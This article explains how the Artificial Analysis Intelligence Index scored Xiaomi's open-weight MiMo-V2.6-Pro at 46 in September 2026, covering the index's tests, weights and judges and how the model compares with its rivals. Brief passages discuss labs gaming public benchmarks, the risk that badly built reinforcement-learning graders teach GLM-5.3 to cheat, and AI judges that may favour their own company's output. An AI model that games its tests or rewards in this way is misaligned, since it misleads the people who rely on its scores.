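# MiMo-V2.6-Pro's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and its rivals, September 2026

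## How the Intelligence Index turns ten tests into one score

MiMo-V2.6-Pro is a large language model that Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of electronics and cars, released on 21 September 2026. It scored 46 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines a model's results on ten tests into a number between 0 and 100. That was the highest score at the time for a model with freely downloadable parameters, ahead of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Kimi K3, from its rival Moonshot. The score comes from version 4.3.2 of the index, which was in use from September to October 2026. Each version has its own set of tests, weights and graders, so scores from different versions are on different scales, even when the version numbers are close.

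Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters (the numbers it acquires in training) and run the model. A proprietary model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is available only through its maker's service or hosts that the maker has licensed. Artificial Analysis's product page *MiMo-V2.6-Pro* lists the model as open-weight, under the permissive MIT licence, with 1.0 trillion parameters. Only 42 billion of them are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). This design, called mixture-of-experts, requires much less computation than the model's full size suggests.

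Many models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their makers often let users choose how much. Labels such as "(high)" and "(max)" after a model's name show this reasoning effort. More effort usually produces a better answer but costs more, so Artificial Analysis scores each setting separately; OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had five settings in September. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It runs a command or opens a file, reads the result, and decides on the next step, until it submits its work or runs out of turns. Four of the ten tests, with 40% of the weight, run the model as an agent.

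### The company behind the index

Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron founded Artificial Analysis, which is headquartered in San Francisco. The company lists Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Andrew Ng among its investors. The founders told its history in Latent Space's podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026). Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant in 2023 and found nobody who independently compared models on quality, speed and cost. The two put up a website as a side project in January 2024. Two years later they had just over 20 staff.

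Artificial Analysis runs every test itself because labs' own numbers aren't comparable. Each lab prompts its model in its own way, which can change a score by a few points. Hill-Smith cited Google, which gave Gemini 1.0 Ultra 32 worked examples in every subject to beat GPT-4 on a well-known knowledge test. Artificial Analysis gives all models the same instructions and no examples.

Artificial Analysis's website is free to use. The company makes its money from market research subscriptions and private benchmarking, some of it for companies that build AI. "No one pays to be on the website," Hill-Smith told Latent Space, but some of the companies on it pay for other services. A company brochure (Artificial Analysis, 2025) invited readers to join "the world's leading AI labs and enterprises" as subscribers, from $3,000 a quarter, and offered "AI Launch Support", with brand assets and independent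 validation. This is an ordinary conflict of interest, like that of credit-rating agencies. Nothing in the public record suggests that a payment has changed a score.

The main safeguard is what the founders call a mystery shopper policy. A lab that wants results ready on launch day may give Artificial Analysis private access to a model, which could be better than the one the public gets. So the company also registers accounts under other domains and repeats its tests without the lab knowing. Outsiders can also check open-weight models by downloading the same parameters and running the public tests themselves.

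### The ten tests

In version 4.3.2 the tests fell into four categories: agents (30%), coding (20%), general (30%) and scientific reasoning (20%). The table has eleven rows because one test, AA-Omniscience, yields two scores. A held-out test is one whose questions or answers stay private, so that a lab can't train a model on them.

| Component | What the model has to do | Grading | Held out? | Weight |
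|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Produce spreadsheets, slides and memos for 91 tasks in four simulated business projects | AI judges apply a checklist and compare pairs of submissions; Elo rating | Yes | 15% |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Produce work files for 220 tasks from 44 occupations | AI judges compare pairs of submissions; Elo rating | No | 10% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Carry out 657 workflows across simulated business apps | Programs inspect the final state of the apps | Yes | 5% |
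| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Finish 66 technical jobs from a command line | Test programs, all of which must pass | No | 10% |
| SciCode | Write Python code for scientific computing problems | Test programs, with credit for each sub-problem | No | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | Answer 6,000 factual questions from memory | AI judge with a reference answer | Yes | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | Decline a question instead of answering it wrongly | Same judge, same questions | Yes | 5% |
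| GDP.pdf | Answer 100 tasks on long professional documents, 4,592 pages in all | AI judge with 1,275 criteria; a task counts only if all its criteria are met | No | 10% |
| AA-LCR v1.1 | Answer 100 questions, each on about 100,000 tokens of documents | AI judge with a reference answer | No | 5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer 2,158 very hard academic questions | AI judge with a reference answer | No | 10% |
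| CritPt | Solve 70 unpublished research-level physics problems | The test authors' grading server | Solutions only | 10% |

AA-Briefcase carries the most weight and is probably the least familiar. Each of its four projects runs over several simulated weeks. The agent works from thousands of messy office files, such as Slack exports, interview transcripts, board papers and emails. It has up to 500 turns per task and no internet access. For later weeks it may get standard versions of the earlier work, so that mistakes in one week don't carry over to the next. When the test came out in June 2026, the best model met every criterion on 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the criteria.

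The other components also calculate their percentages differently. AutomationBench-AA gives the agent objectives, such as updating a customer's record, and guardrails, which are conditions that are met at the start and must stay met. A model that breaks any guardrail scores zero on the task. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed. Artificial Analysis reported 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra (max), though the model completed every objective without breaking a guardrail on only 41.6% of the workflows. GDP.pdf gives no partial credit. GPT-6 Astra led that test in early September with 33.2%, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported when the test joined the index.

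A score of 46 is a blend of strict pass rates, lenient pass rates and rescaled ratings, not the percentage of tasks a model can do. It is useful for comparing models that took the same tests.

### From test results to index points

The index is a weighted sum. Write *s* for a model's result on a component, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and *w* for that component's weight in percent. Then

Index = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₁₁*s*₁₁

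and since the weights add up to 100, the highest possible score is 100. Most results are already shares between 0 and 1. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, for instance, every model attempts each of the 66 jobs three times, and *s* is the share of attempts that pass. Ten percentage points more on that test are worth 10 × 0.10 = 1 index point. One additional job, solved on all three attempts, is worth about 0.15.

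AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA need a conversion first, because their results are Elo ratings. Elo comes from chess. It works out a strength for each player from many head-to-head games, and on the usual scale a player who is 100 points ahead should win about 64% of the time. Here a game consists of two models' submissions for the same task, and a judge picks the better one or calls a tie. (AA-Briefcase combines three ratings: one for the quality of the analysis, one for presentation, and one from the checklist, which the company turns into simulated games.) Artificial Analysis then converts the rating:

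*s* = (Elo − 500) / 2000, limited to the range 0 to 1

A rating of 500 or below gives *s* = 0, and a rating of 2500 gives *s* = 1. Between those ratings, a gain of 100 Elo points on AA-Briefcase raises *s* by 0.05 and the index by 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 points. The same gain on GDPval-AA, which has a lower weight, raises the index by 0.5 points.

Elo ratings have no natural zero, so the scale is set by fixing one model's rating as an anchor. On AA-Briefcase, the anchor is OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort, fixed at 1000, which converts to 3.75 index points. On GDPval-AA, it is DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at maximum effort, fixed at 1600, which converts to 5.5 index points.

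On AA-Omniscience, two models with equal knowledge can score several index points apart because one of them guesses. The accuracy component is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, and the index uses 1 minus that rate. A model that gets 40% of the questions right, gets 30% wrong and declines the other 30% earns 4 points for accuracy. It earns another 2.5 for the hallucination component, because half of its responses that were not correct were wrong answers. If it had declined every question it didn't know, it would have earned 9 points instead of 6.5. A model that declined all 6,000 questions would still earn 5 points.

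### What versions 4.3.1 and 4.3.2 changed

Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3 on 7 September. Two patches followed that month, and neither changed the tasks or the weights. Version 4.3.1 replaced the judges that compare submissions on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA with newer models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The checklist on AA-Briefcase kept its older panel of Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

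Version 4.3.2 moved the anchor of GDPval-AA to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and changed the statistics on both tests. The ordinary way to fit such ratings, the Bradley-Terry model, takes each verdict at face value. Its extension Crowd-BT allows for judges who sometimes pick the weaker submission. If *p* is the chance that the first submission really is the better one, and *η* the reliability of the judge, then the chance that the judge prefers the first is

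*ηp* + (1 − *η*)(1 − *p*)

Correcting for the judge's errors can change a model's index score. Suppose *η* is 0.9 (a made-up figure; the company fits the real one to past verdicts) and one model wins 80% of its games against another. Taken at face value, that win rate gives a lead of about 240 Elo points. The correction raises the win rate to 87.5% and the lead to nearly 340. The extra hundred points would be worth about 0.7 points on the index through AA-Briefcase alone, though neither model has done anything differently. Artificial Analysis says that the ratings shifted while the order of the models largely stayed the same, as one would expect. Because the ratings shifted, scores from versions 4.3 and 4.3.2 don't belong in the same ranking.

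Elo ratings change as new models join the games, so Artificial Analysis freezes the rating that counts toward a model's index score on the day it adds the model. The rating on the website keeps changing. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka found in *AA Intelligence Index* that, because of this difference and rounding, the published parts of a version 5.0 score may not add up to the official total.

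A one-point lead on the index is weak evidence that one model is better than another. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company repeats its tests until the index is accurate to within one point either way at 95% confidence. He was describing version 3, which relied more on short questions with definite answers. In version 4.3.2, each model gets only one run on AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and AutomationBench-AA, which together carry 30% of the weight, so there is little reason to assume the margin has shrunk.

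### Public questions and the problem of gaming

Six tests with public questions and answers make up 55% of the index by weight: GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode, GDP.pdf, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam. A lab could train its model on those tasks, either deliberately or because copies ended up in its training data. This would raise the model's scores without making it better at anything else.

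Artificial Analysis accepts the point and has been shifting weight toward held-out tests. Their share was 20% until early September. Artificial Analysis raised it to 40% in version 4.2 "to prevent gaming", and then to 45% in version 4.3. Even these tests are not completely secret. The company had published 600 of the 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions as a sample, and for CritPt only the solutions are secret. Artificial Analysis also tests models through online services, so held-out questions pass through the servers of whoever hosts the model, which for a new release is often the lab that made it.

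In 2025 researchers from Cohere Labs, Princeton and MIT argued that large companies could gain an edge on LMArena, a leaderboard where users vote on pairs of answers. According to The Decoder, they said companies could test variants of a model privately and publish only the results they liked. LMArena denied any favouritism and said in *Our response* that every provider may submit as many variants as its capacity allows. The private benchmarking that Artificial Analysis sells would raise the same worry if it included the held-out tests, since a lab could then release whichever candidate happened to do best on them.

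Secrecy also doesn't stop a lab from training hard for the *kind* of task in a test. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that this was the biggest problem, though he was careful not to call it cheating. He said models had become superb at competition mathematics, but only some of that skill carried over to the work people wanted from them. He saw "no silver bullet" except to keep building new tests. The company has done so, and as a result the index's scores go out of date within weeks.

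### AI models as judges

Programs grade only four of the tests, AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0, SciCode and CritPt, which make up 35% of the index. Language models grade the other 65%. On AA-Omniscience, AA-LCR and Humanity's Last Exam, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna compares each answer with a reference answer, which leaves little room for bias when, for example, the answer is a date. There is more room for bias in the 25% that comes from AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, because a model judges which of two reports is better and may prefer writing that resembles its own.

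The three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, are also ranked on the index. On version 4.3, Claude Opus 5 scored 51 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47. Artificial Analysis says it guards against favoritism by hiding the models' names, shuffling the order of submissions, and using judges from three competing companies. But a single judge, picked at random, decides each comparison, so a model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google is judged by a model from the same company about a third of the time. The exception is GDPval-AA tasks with audio or video files, which Gemini 3.8 Flash always judges.

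The founders told Latent Space that they had looked for self-preference in Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier judge on GDPval-AA, and found none. Artificial Analysis later reported "minimal bias" in a different panel, on a legal test outside the index. Both findings are reassuring, but neither covers the three judges used in version 4.3.2. Self-preference matters less for comparing open-weight models than for the overall ranking, because no judge comes from Xiaomi, Z.ai or Moonshot. A judge that favoured its own family would tend to lower all three companies' models relative to the American ones, but would have no obvious reason to favour one of the three over the others.

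### English text, and little else

The suite consists mostly of English text, with a small role for images. On GDP.pdf, models that accept images receive images of the pages as well as the extracted text, and on AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA they can open image files. Artificial Analysis drops the Humanity's Last Exam questions that contain images, to keep text-only models comparable. MiMo-V2.6-Pro accepts speech and video as well as text and images, but no component tests speech or video understanding, so text-only models lose no points for lacking those inputs.

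Artificial Analysis tests vision and speech separately, and its Multilingual Index covers sixteen languages, including Chinese. Separating them is fair as long as readers also consult those results. Xiaomi sells phones and cars that people talk to, often in Chinese, and for those products the separate results may well be more informative than the Intelligence Index score of 46.

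## January to early September 2026: changing leaders and changing tests

Five Chinese companies (Z.ai, Moonshot, Xiaomi, DeepSeek and MiniMax) held or shared the lead among open-weight models at some point between January and early September 2026. Artificial Analysis revised the index four times in that period. Most changes of leader were due to new models, but at least one was partly due to new tests.

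### Version 4.0: from GLM-4.7 to a tie at 54

Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.0 of the index in January. It dropped MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming) because they were saturated, meaning that the best models answered almost every question correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance, scored 97% on AIME 2025. GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience and CritPt replaced them. GPT-5.2 had the best result on CritPt, with 11.6%. It also led the new version of the index with 51, while Z.ai's GLM-4.7 led the open-weight models with 42, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI.

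Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 then took the open-weight lead with 47. Z.ai took it back on 11 February with GLM-5, the first open-weight model to reach 50 on version 4.0. GLM-5 had 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.7. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5* (2026) attributed the eight-point jump to better agentic work and fewer made-up answers. GLM-5's hallucination rate was 56 percentage points lower than GLM-4.7's, because the new model declined far more of the questions it couldn't answer. It still trailed Claude Opus 4.6 (53) and GPT-5.2 (51), according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

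Xiaomi was close behind with a much smaller model, MiMo-V2-Flash, which scored 41, one point less than GLM-4.7. It had 309 billion parameters, with 15 billion active, half as many as GLM-4.7. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) explains how Xiaomi's engineers reduced the computing resources needed to run the model. In a standard language model, every layer compares each token with all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of memory and computation in long texts. In MiMo-V2-Flash, 39 of the 48 layers compare each token only with its nearest neighbours, in a window of 128 tokens. The other nine layers cover the whole text. This cuts the memory and computation for these comparisons almost sixfold.

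In Xiaomi's trials on a 32-billion-parameter test model, the narrow window at first lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.3 to 54.9. The engineers then added a learned term that lets the model give little or no weight to the tokens in view, and the score rose to 58.3. With that term, the narrow window also averaged 46.3 on hard reasoning tests, against 42.4 for full comparison. A wider window of 512 tokens did worse on long documents. The engineers guessed that a narrow window separates the roles of the two kinds of layer more clearly, but they had no direct evidence for this.

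Xiaomi's next model, MiMo-V2-Pro, scored 49 in March, one point behind GLM-5. Artificial Analysis' *MiMo-V2-Pro* (2026) reports that the model was slightly ahead of GLM-5 on GDPval-AA (1426 Elo to 1406) and used about 30% fewer tokens over the whole index. Xiaomi sold it only through its own service and released no weights at launch, so it didn't count in the open-weight ranking.

Three strong open-weight models came out within a week in April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54, three points behind the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026). Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, this time with downloadable weights, also scored 54. It was the same size as the later MiMo-V2.6-Pro. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. By 30 April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 60, six points ahead of the best of these open-weight models, compared with a gap of about thirteen points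 a year earlier.

The six-point gap was an average over very uneven results. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared the three newcomers with GPT-5.5 on the hardest tests. The newcomers scored 4–12% on CritPt, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5, and 43–46% on Terminal-Bench Hard, compared with 61%. The open-weight models kept up better on easier tests. Kimi K2.6 scored 96% on τ²-Bench Telecom, in which the model works on a simulated phone company's help desk.

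### Version 4.1 and the arrival of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

On 16 June Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1 of the index, which replaced the phone company help-desk test with τ³-Banking, a harder help-desk test at a bank. It also replaced Terminal-Bench Hard with Terminal-Bench 2.1 and dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because IFBench no longer separated the leading models. A panel of three AI judges replaced the single judge for GDPval-AA, and agents could now take 250 turns per task instead of 100. The agents category rose from 25% of the index to 34%.

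DeepSeek V4 Pro and a new model from MiniMax, M3, now led the open-weight models with 44. Kimi K2.6 had 43 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro had 42. Those two had been two points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, before the new tests reversed the order, but differences this small mean little on either version of the index. The gap to GPT-5.5 is more informative. It grew from six points to eleven, as GPT-5.5 fell from 60 to 55 and the best open-weight score fell from 54 to 44.

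The tie at 44 lasted one day. On 17 June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51, up 11 from GLM-5.1, a model of the same size. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) highlighted its progress in scientific reasoning, with gains of 16 percentage points on CritPt and 12 on Humanity's Last Exam. Under the weights at the time, those gains added 1.0 and 1.4 points to the index score. Gains of 16 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 15 on τ³-Banking added 2.6 and 2.1, so most of the rise came from agentic work. GLM-5.2 also generated 43,000 tokens per task, up from 26,000 for GLM-5.1.

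Kimi K3 followed on 16 July with 57, behind only Claude Fable 5 (60) and GPT-5.6 Sol (59). Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) pointed out that until June only Anthropic and OpenAI had had a model above 50. By mid-July six companies had one. Kimi K3 was at first available only through Moonshot's own service, so GLM-5.2 kept the open-weight lead until Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July.

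Much of Kimi K3's advantage probably came from its size. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6, and 104 billion are active for each token, up from 32 billion. According to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 896 experts, the small sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, and effectively activates 16 of them. Moonshot also says the new design gets about 2.5 times as much out of scaling as Kimi K2 did.

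The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the model's weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Running it therefore takes a cluster of expensive chips. Kimi K3 also has its own licence, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* describes commercial use as "allowed with restrictions". The licence of the original Kimi K2 asked only very large commercial products to display the model's name. GLM-5 and GLM-5.2 both came under the permissive MIT licence.

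### August: a patch, and GLM-5.3

On 6 August Artificial Analysis released version 4.1.1 of the index. It replaced three ageing AI graders with GPT-5.6 Luna and updated τ³-Banking, whose grader had misjudged some runs in which the agent hit a problem and then recovered. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most scores moved by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7. Kimi K3's published score rose from 57 in mid-July to 60 in mid-August. Even allowing for rounding, that is more than two points, so either Kimi K3 was among the models that gained most from the patch or something else changed in those weeks.

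Caixin's *Z.AI Pushes AI Model With Coding Edge to Rival Anthropic, Open AI* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Artificial Analysis dates the release to 18 August, perhaps because Z.ai at first offered the model only to subscribers of its coding plan. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on version 4.1.1 of the index, level with Kimi K3 and seven points above GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.3 is built on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and, unlike Kimi K3, is no larger than its predecessor. It has about 750 billion parameters, with 40 billion active. "Scaling post-training is all we did," Z.ai wrote in its announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Post-training is all the training that follows the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. For GLM-5.3 it included a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and its developers adjust it toward the attempts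 that scored well.

Z.ai needed more practice tasks than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build many of them, and sometimes the reward signals too. One task put the model in a machine-learning engineer's working environment, where it had to find why a training program had slowed down, fix the problem, and prove that the fix hadn't damaged the output. A badly made task of this kind can teach a model to cheat. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, another DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai therefore built each automatic grader without showing it the reference solution. Z.ai trusted a grader only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

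The training also made GLM-5.3 much better at breaking into software than Z.ai had expected. On ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, it scored 54.4%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5. Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks so that security partners could test the model first. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open-weight models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Kimi K3 was weaker at this kind of work, scoring 32.2% on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests. The US and British AI safety institutes had found in July that it never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks.

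### Two new versions in September

Artificial Analysis had held back changes to keep the index stable during the big summer launches. On 4 September it decided it couldn't wait for version 5 and released part of the planned overhaul as version 4.2. It removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the test was saturated. GLM-5.2 had scored 89% on it in June, and GLM-5.3 reached 92%. The new version added AA-Briefcase, with a weight of 15%, and GDP.pdf, with 10%. To make room, Artificial Analysis halved the weight of GDPval-AA to 10% and cut τ³-Banking from 14% to 5% and Terminal-Bench from 16% to 10%. It raised the weight of CritPt, still among the hardest tests, from 6% to 10%.

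Artificial Analysis included AA-Briefcase, a held-out test, in version 4.2 partly to make the index harder to game. It also corrected errors in the AA-LCR answer key and raised the time limit for SciCode programs from one minute to five, because correct but slow code had been failing.

Three days later, version 4.3 replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, another held-out test, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Artificial Analysis also switched the software that runs the agent on Terminal-Bench, so the harder tasks are not the only reason results differ between the two editions. GLM-5.2 had solved 78% of the tasks in the older edition, while GPT-6 Astra, the best model on the new one, solved 59%.

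### How unchanged models lost up to half their score

The table shows ten models' scores on these versions. A dash means that the model wasn't out yet or that the company's announcements give no score for it.

| Model | 4.0 (April) | 4.1 (June–July) | 4.1.1 (August) | 4.3 (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | – | 26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (max) | 52 | 44 | – | – |
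| GLM-5.2 (max) | – | 51 | 53 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 57 | 60 | 44 |
| GLM-5.3 (max) | – | – | 60 | 44 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | – | 59 | 61 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 60 | 62 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | – | – | 63 | 51 |

MiMo-V2.5-Pro's score fell from 54 to 26 in less than five months, and GLM-5.2's fell from 51 to 34 in less than three, though neither model had become worse at anything. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* gives both September scores. Someone who compared only MiMo-V2.5-Pro's 54 in April with MiMo-V2.6-Pro's 46 in September would wrongly conclude that Xiaomi's newer model was worse.

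In June, GLM-5.2 got more than a third of its 51 points from two tests that were no longer in the index by 7 September. It scored 78% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which earned it 12.5 of a possible 16 points, and 89% on GPQA Diamond, which earned it 5.3 of a possible 6. Models earned far fewer points on the replacement tests. GDP.pdf could add up to 10 points, but even the newer GLM-5.3 earned only 1.1, because it met every criterion on just 11% of the tasks.

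The new tests also lowered the scores of open-weight models more than those of the leading proprietary ones. Between versions 4.1.1 and 4.3, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each lost 12 points, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 14, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each lost 16, and GLM-5.2 lost 19. In August the best open-weight models were three points behind Claude Opus 5, and in September the same models were seven points behind.

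One possible reason is that the Chinese labs had trained harder for the old public tests. Another is that the new tests demand more of the long, complicated work at which the proprietary models were already better, as results on CritPt and Terminal-Bench Hard had suggested in April. The index doesn't show which explanation is right. Kimi K3 doesn't neatly fit the first, because in July it had come second on AA-Briefcase, a private test, with 1547 Elo to Claude Fable 5's 1583, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

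Kimi K3's weakness was Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it solved only 13% of the jobs, against 42% for GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max)とKimi K3 (Max)* lists these results for version 4.3.2, which has the same tasks. The difference is worth 2.9 index points. Kimi K3 recovered about 1.1 of them on GDP.pdf, where it scored 22%. It may have had an advantage there because it accepts images and GLM-5.3 doesn't.

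On 7 September the two models shared the open-weight lead at 44, nine points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3-Flash was third with 42, although it has only 320 billion parameters. Z.ai had first offered it anonymously as Ox Alpha, then released it under the MIT licence. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, had 40, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, an update of the April model, had 36. Xiaomi's best model was still MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which had been level with the leaders in spring but was now 18 points behind.

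## 21 September 2026: the score of 46 and the models around it

Two weeks later Xiaomi moved ahead of both leaders with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, released on 21 September, which scored 46 on version 4.3.2 of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Terra vs MiMo-V2.5-Pro* lists its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, at 26 on the same version, so the 20-point rise is a fair measure of Xiaomi's progress. GLM-5.3 had gained half as much over GLM-5.2 on version 4.3.

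### Pro, Flash and UltraSpeed

Xiaomi released three products that day: Pro, the full-size model; Flash, a smaller, cheaper model; and UltraSpeed, a much faster version of Pro sold at a higher price. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) reported that Xiaomi published the weights of Pro and Flash. Pro scored 46 with reasoning switched on.

Reports of UltraSpeed's speed differ. *'Better than DeepSeek'* (Franzen, 2026), a VentureBeat article, gave Xiaomi's figure as up to 20 times Pro's normal speed. *罗福莉带小米登顶全球开源榜首！大规模RL立功，斩杀Grok 4.7* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, put it at up to ten times, or 500 tokens per second in normal use and 1,000 at peak. Both multiples may be right, because Artificial Analysis measured ordinary Pro at 51 tokens per second on 22 September, and 500 and 1,000 are about ten and twenty times that. Xiaomi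 says UltraSpeed's quality is the same as Pro's, but the score of 46 is evidence only about Pro.

Goodtech's *Xiaomi publie MiMo-V2.6 en open source sur fond de plagiat de Claude* (2026) lists Pro at 1.02 trillion parameters. About 4% of them (42 billion) are active for each token, because the model sends each token to only 8 of its 384 experts. 凤凰网 reports that Xiaomi kept the size and base model of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, so the 20-point gain came from further training.

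The model can take in 1 million tokens at once (its context window), which Artificial Analysis equates to about 1,500 A4 pages. The index's long-document test, AA-LCR, fills only about a tenth of that window. The parts of the model that process images and sound are small. *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (Dotson, 2026) lists a vision encoder of 681 million parameters and two audio components of 308 million and 127 million.

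Under the MIT licence, companies may adapt Pro and use it in commercial products without paying Xiaomi. They still need hardware that can run it, and at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up about a terabyte of memory.

### What "first of 114" means

Artificial Analysis ranked MiMo-V2.6-Pro first of 114 open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters on its product page. The median score in this size class was 18. The company has three smaller classes, with upper limits of 4 billion, 40 billion and 150 billion parameters. It compares a model that reasons before answering with all the models in its size class, including those that don't reason.

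On the same day the site listed 674 models in all, about six times as many. These counts probably overstate the number of different models, because a model with several reasoning settings can appear on the list several times. For instance, Artificial Analysis counts six models as GPT-5.6 Terra and two as MiMo-V2.5-Pro in its comparison of the two.

The size limit makes little difference to MiMo's first place. Its closest open-weight rivals were all in the same class, and Franzen described it as the top open-weight model of any size. MiMo would not rank first if proprietary models were included, since at least six of them scored higher.

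Artificial Analysis compares a proprietary model with every model in the same price band, including open-weight ones. If Xiaomi had kept MiMo's weights private, Artificial Analysis would have compared it with a different set of models, and the same score might have given it a different rank.

Artificial Analysis also separates open-weight models with unrestricted licences from those that limit commercial use, such as Kimi K3. For a company that wanted no such limits, MiMo's main rival was GLM-5.3, which scored the same as Kimi K3.

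### The rivals' scores

The table gives each model's best reported score in September. Scores marked 4.3 date from that version's launch on 7 September, and scores marked 4.3.2 date from the days around MiMo's release.

| Model | Company | Weights | Score | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Proprietary | 53 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Proprietary | 53 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | 51 | 4.3 |
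| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Proprietary | 50 | 4.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | Proprietary | 48 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Proprietary | 47 | 4.3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 46 | 4.3.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | Proprietary | 46 | 4.3.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 44 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | Open, restricted | 44 | 4.3 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceX | Proprietary | 44 | 4.3.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Z.ai | Open | 42 | 4.3 |
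| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | Proprietary | 42 | 4.3.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | Proprietary | 41 | 4.3.2 |
| Qwen3.8 | Alibaba | Open | 40 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 39 | 4.3.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Pro | DeepSeek | Open | 36 | 4.3.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | Open | 26 | 4.3.2 |

The table mixes two versions, but the September patches seem to have changed the totals very little. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 42 on both versions and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 26 on both. When 凤凰网 reported MiMo's result, it also gave 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, 52.8 for GPT-6 Astra and 50.7 for Claude Opus 5, which match the 7 September scores after rounding. These are only a few models, though, and another model's score could easily have shifted by half a point.

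All six models above MiMo came from American companies, so 凤凰网 called it first among Chinese models as well as open ones. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leaders shrank from nine points to seven. Xiaomi's own comparison also put MiMo ahead of a model called Qwen3.8 Max. That may be another name for the Qwen3.8 in the table, but the names alone aren't enough to confirm it.

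DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored three points higher than V4.1 Pro, which is odd because Flash is normally the name of the smaller model. Franzen gives V4.1 Pro a score of 36, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, the August update, had on 7 September. He may have meant the August update, or the two models may have had the same score.

### The tie with Grok 4.7

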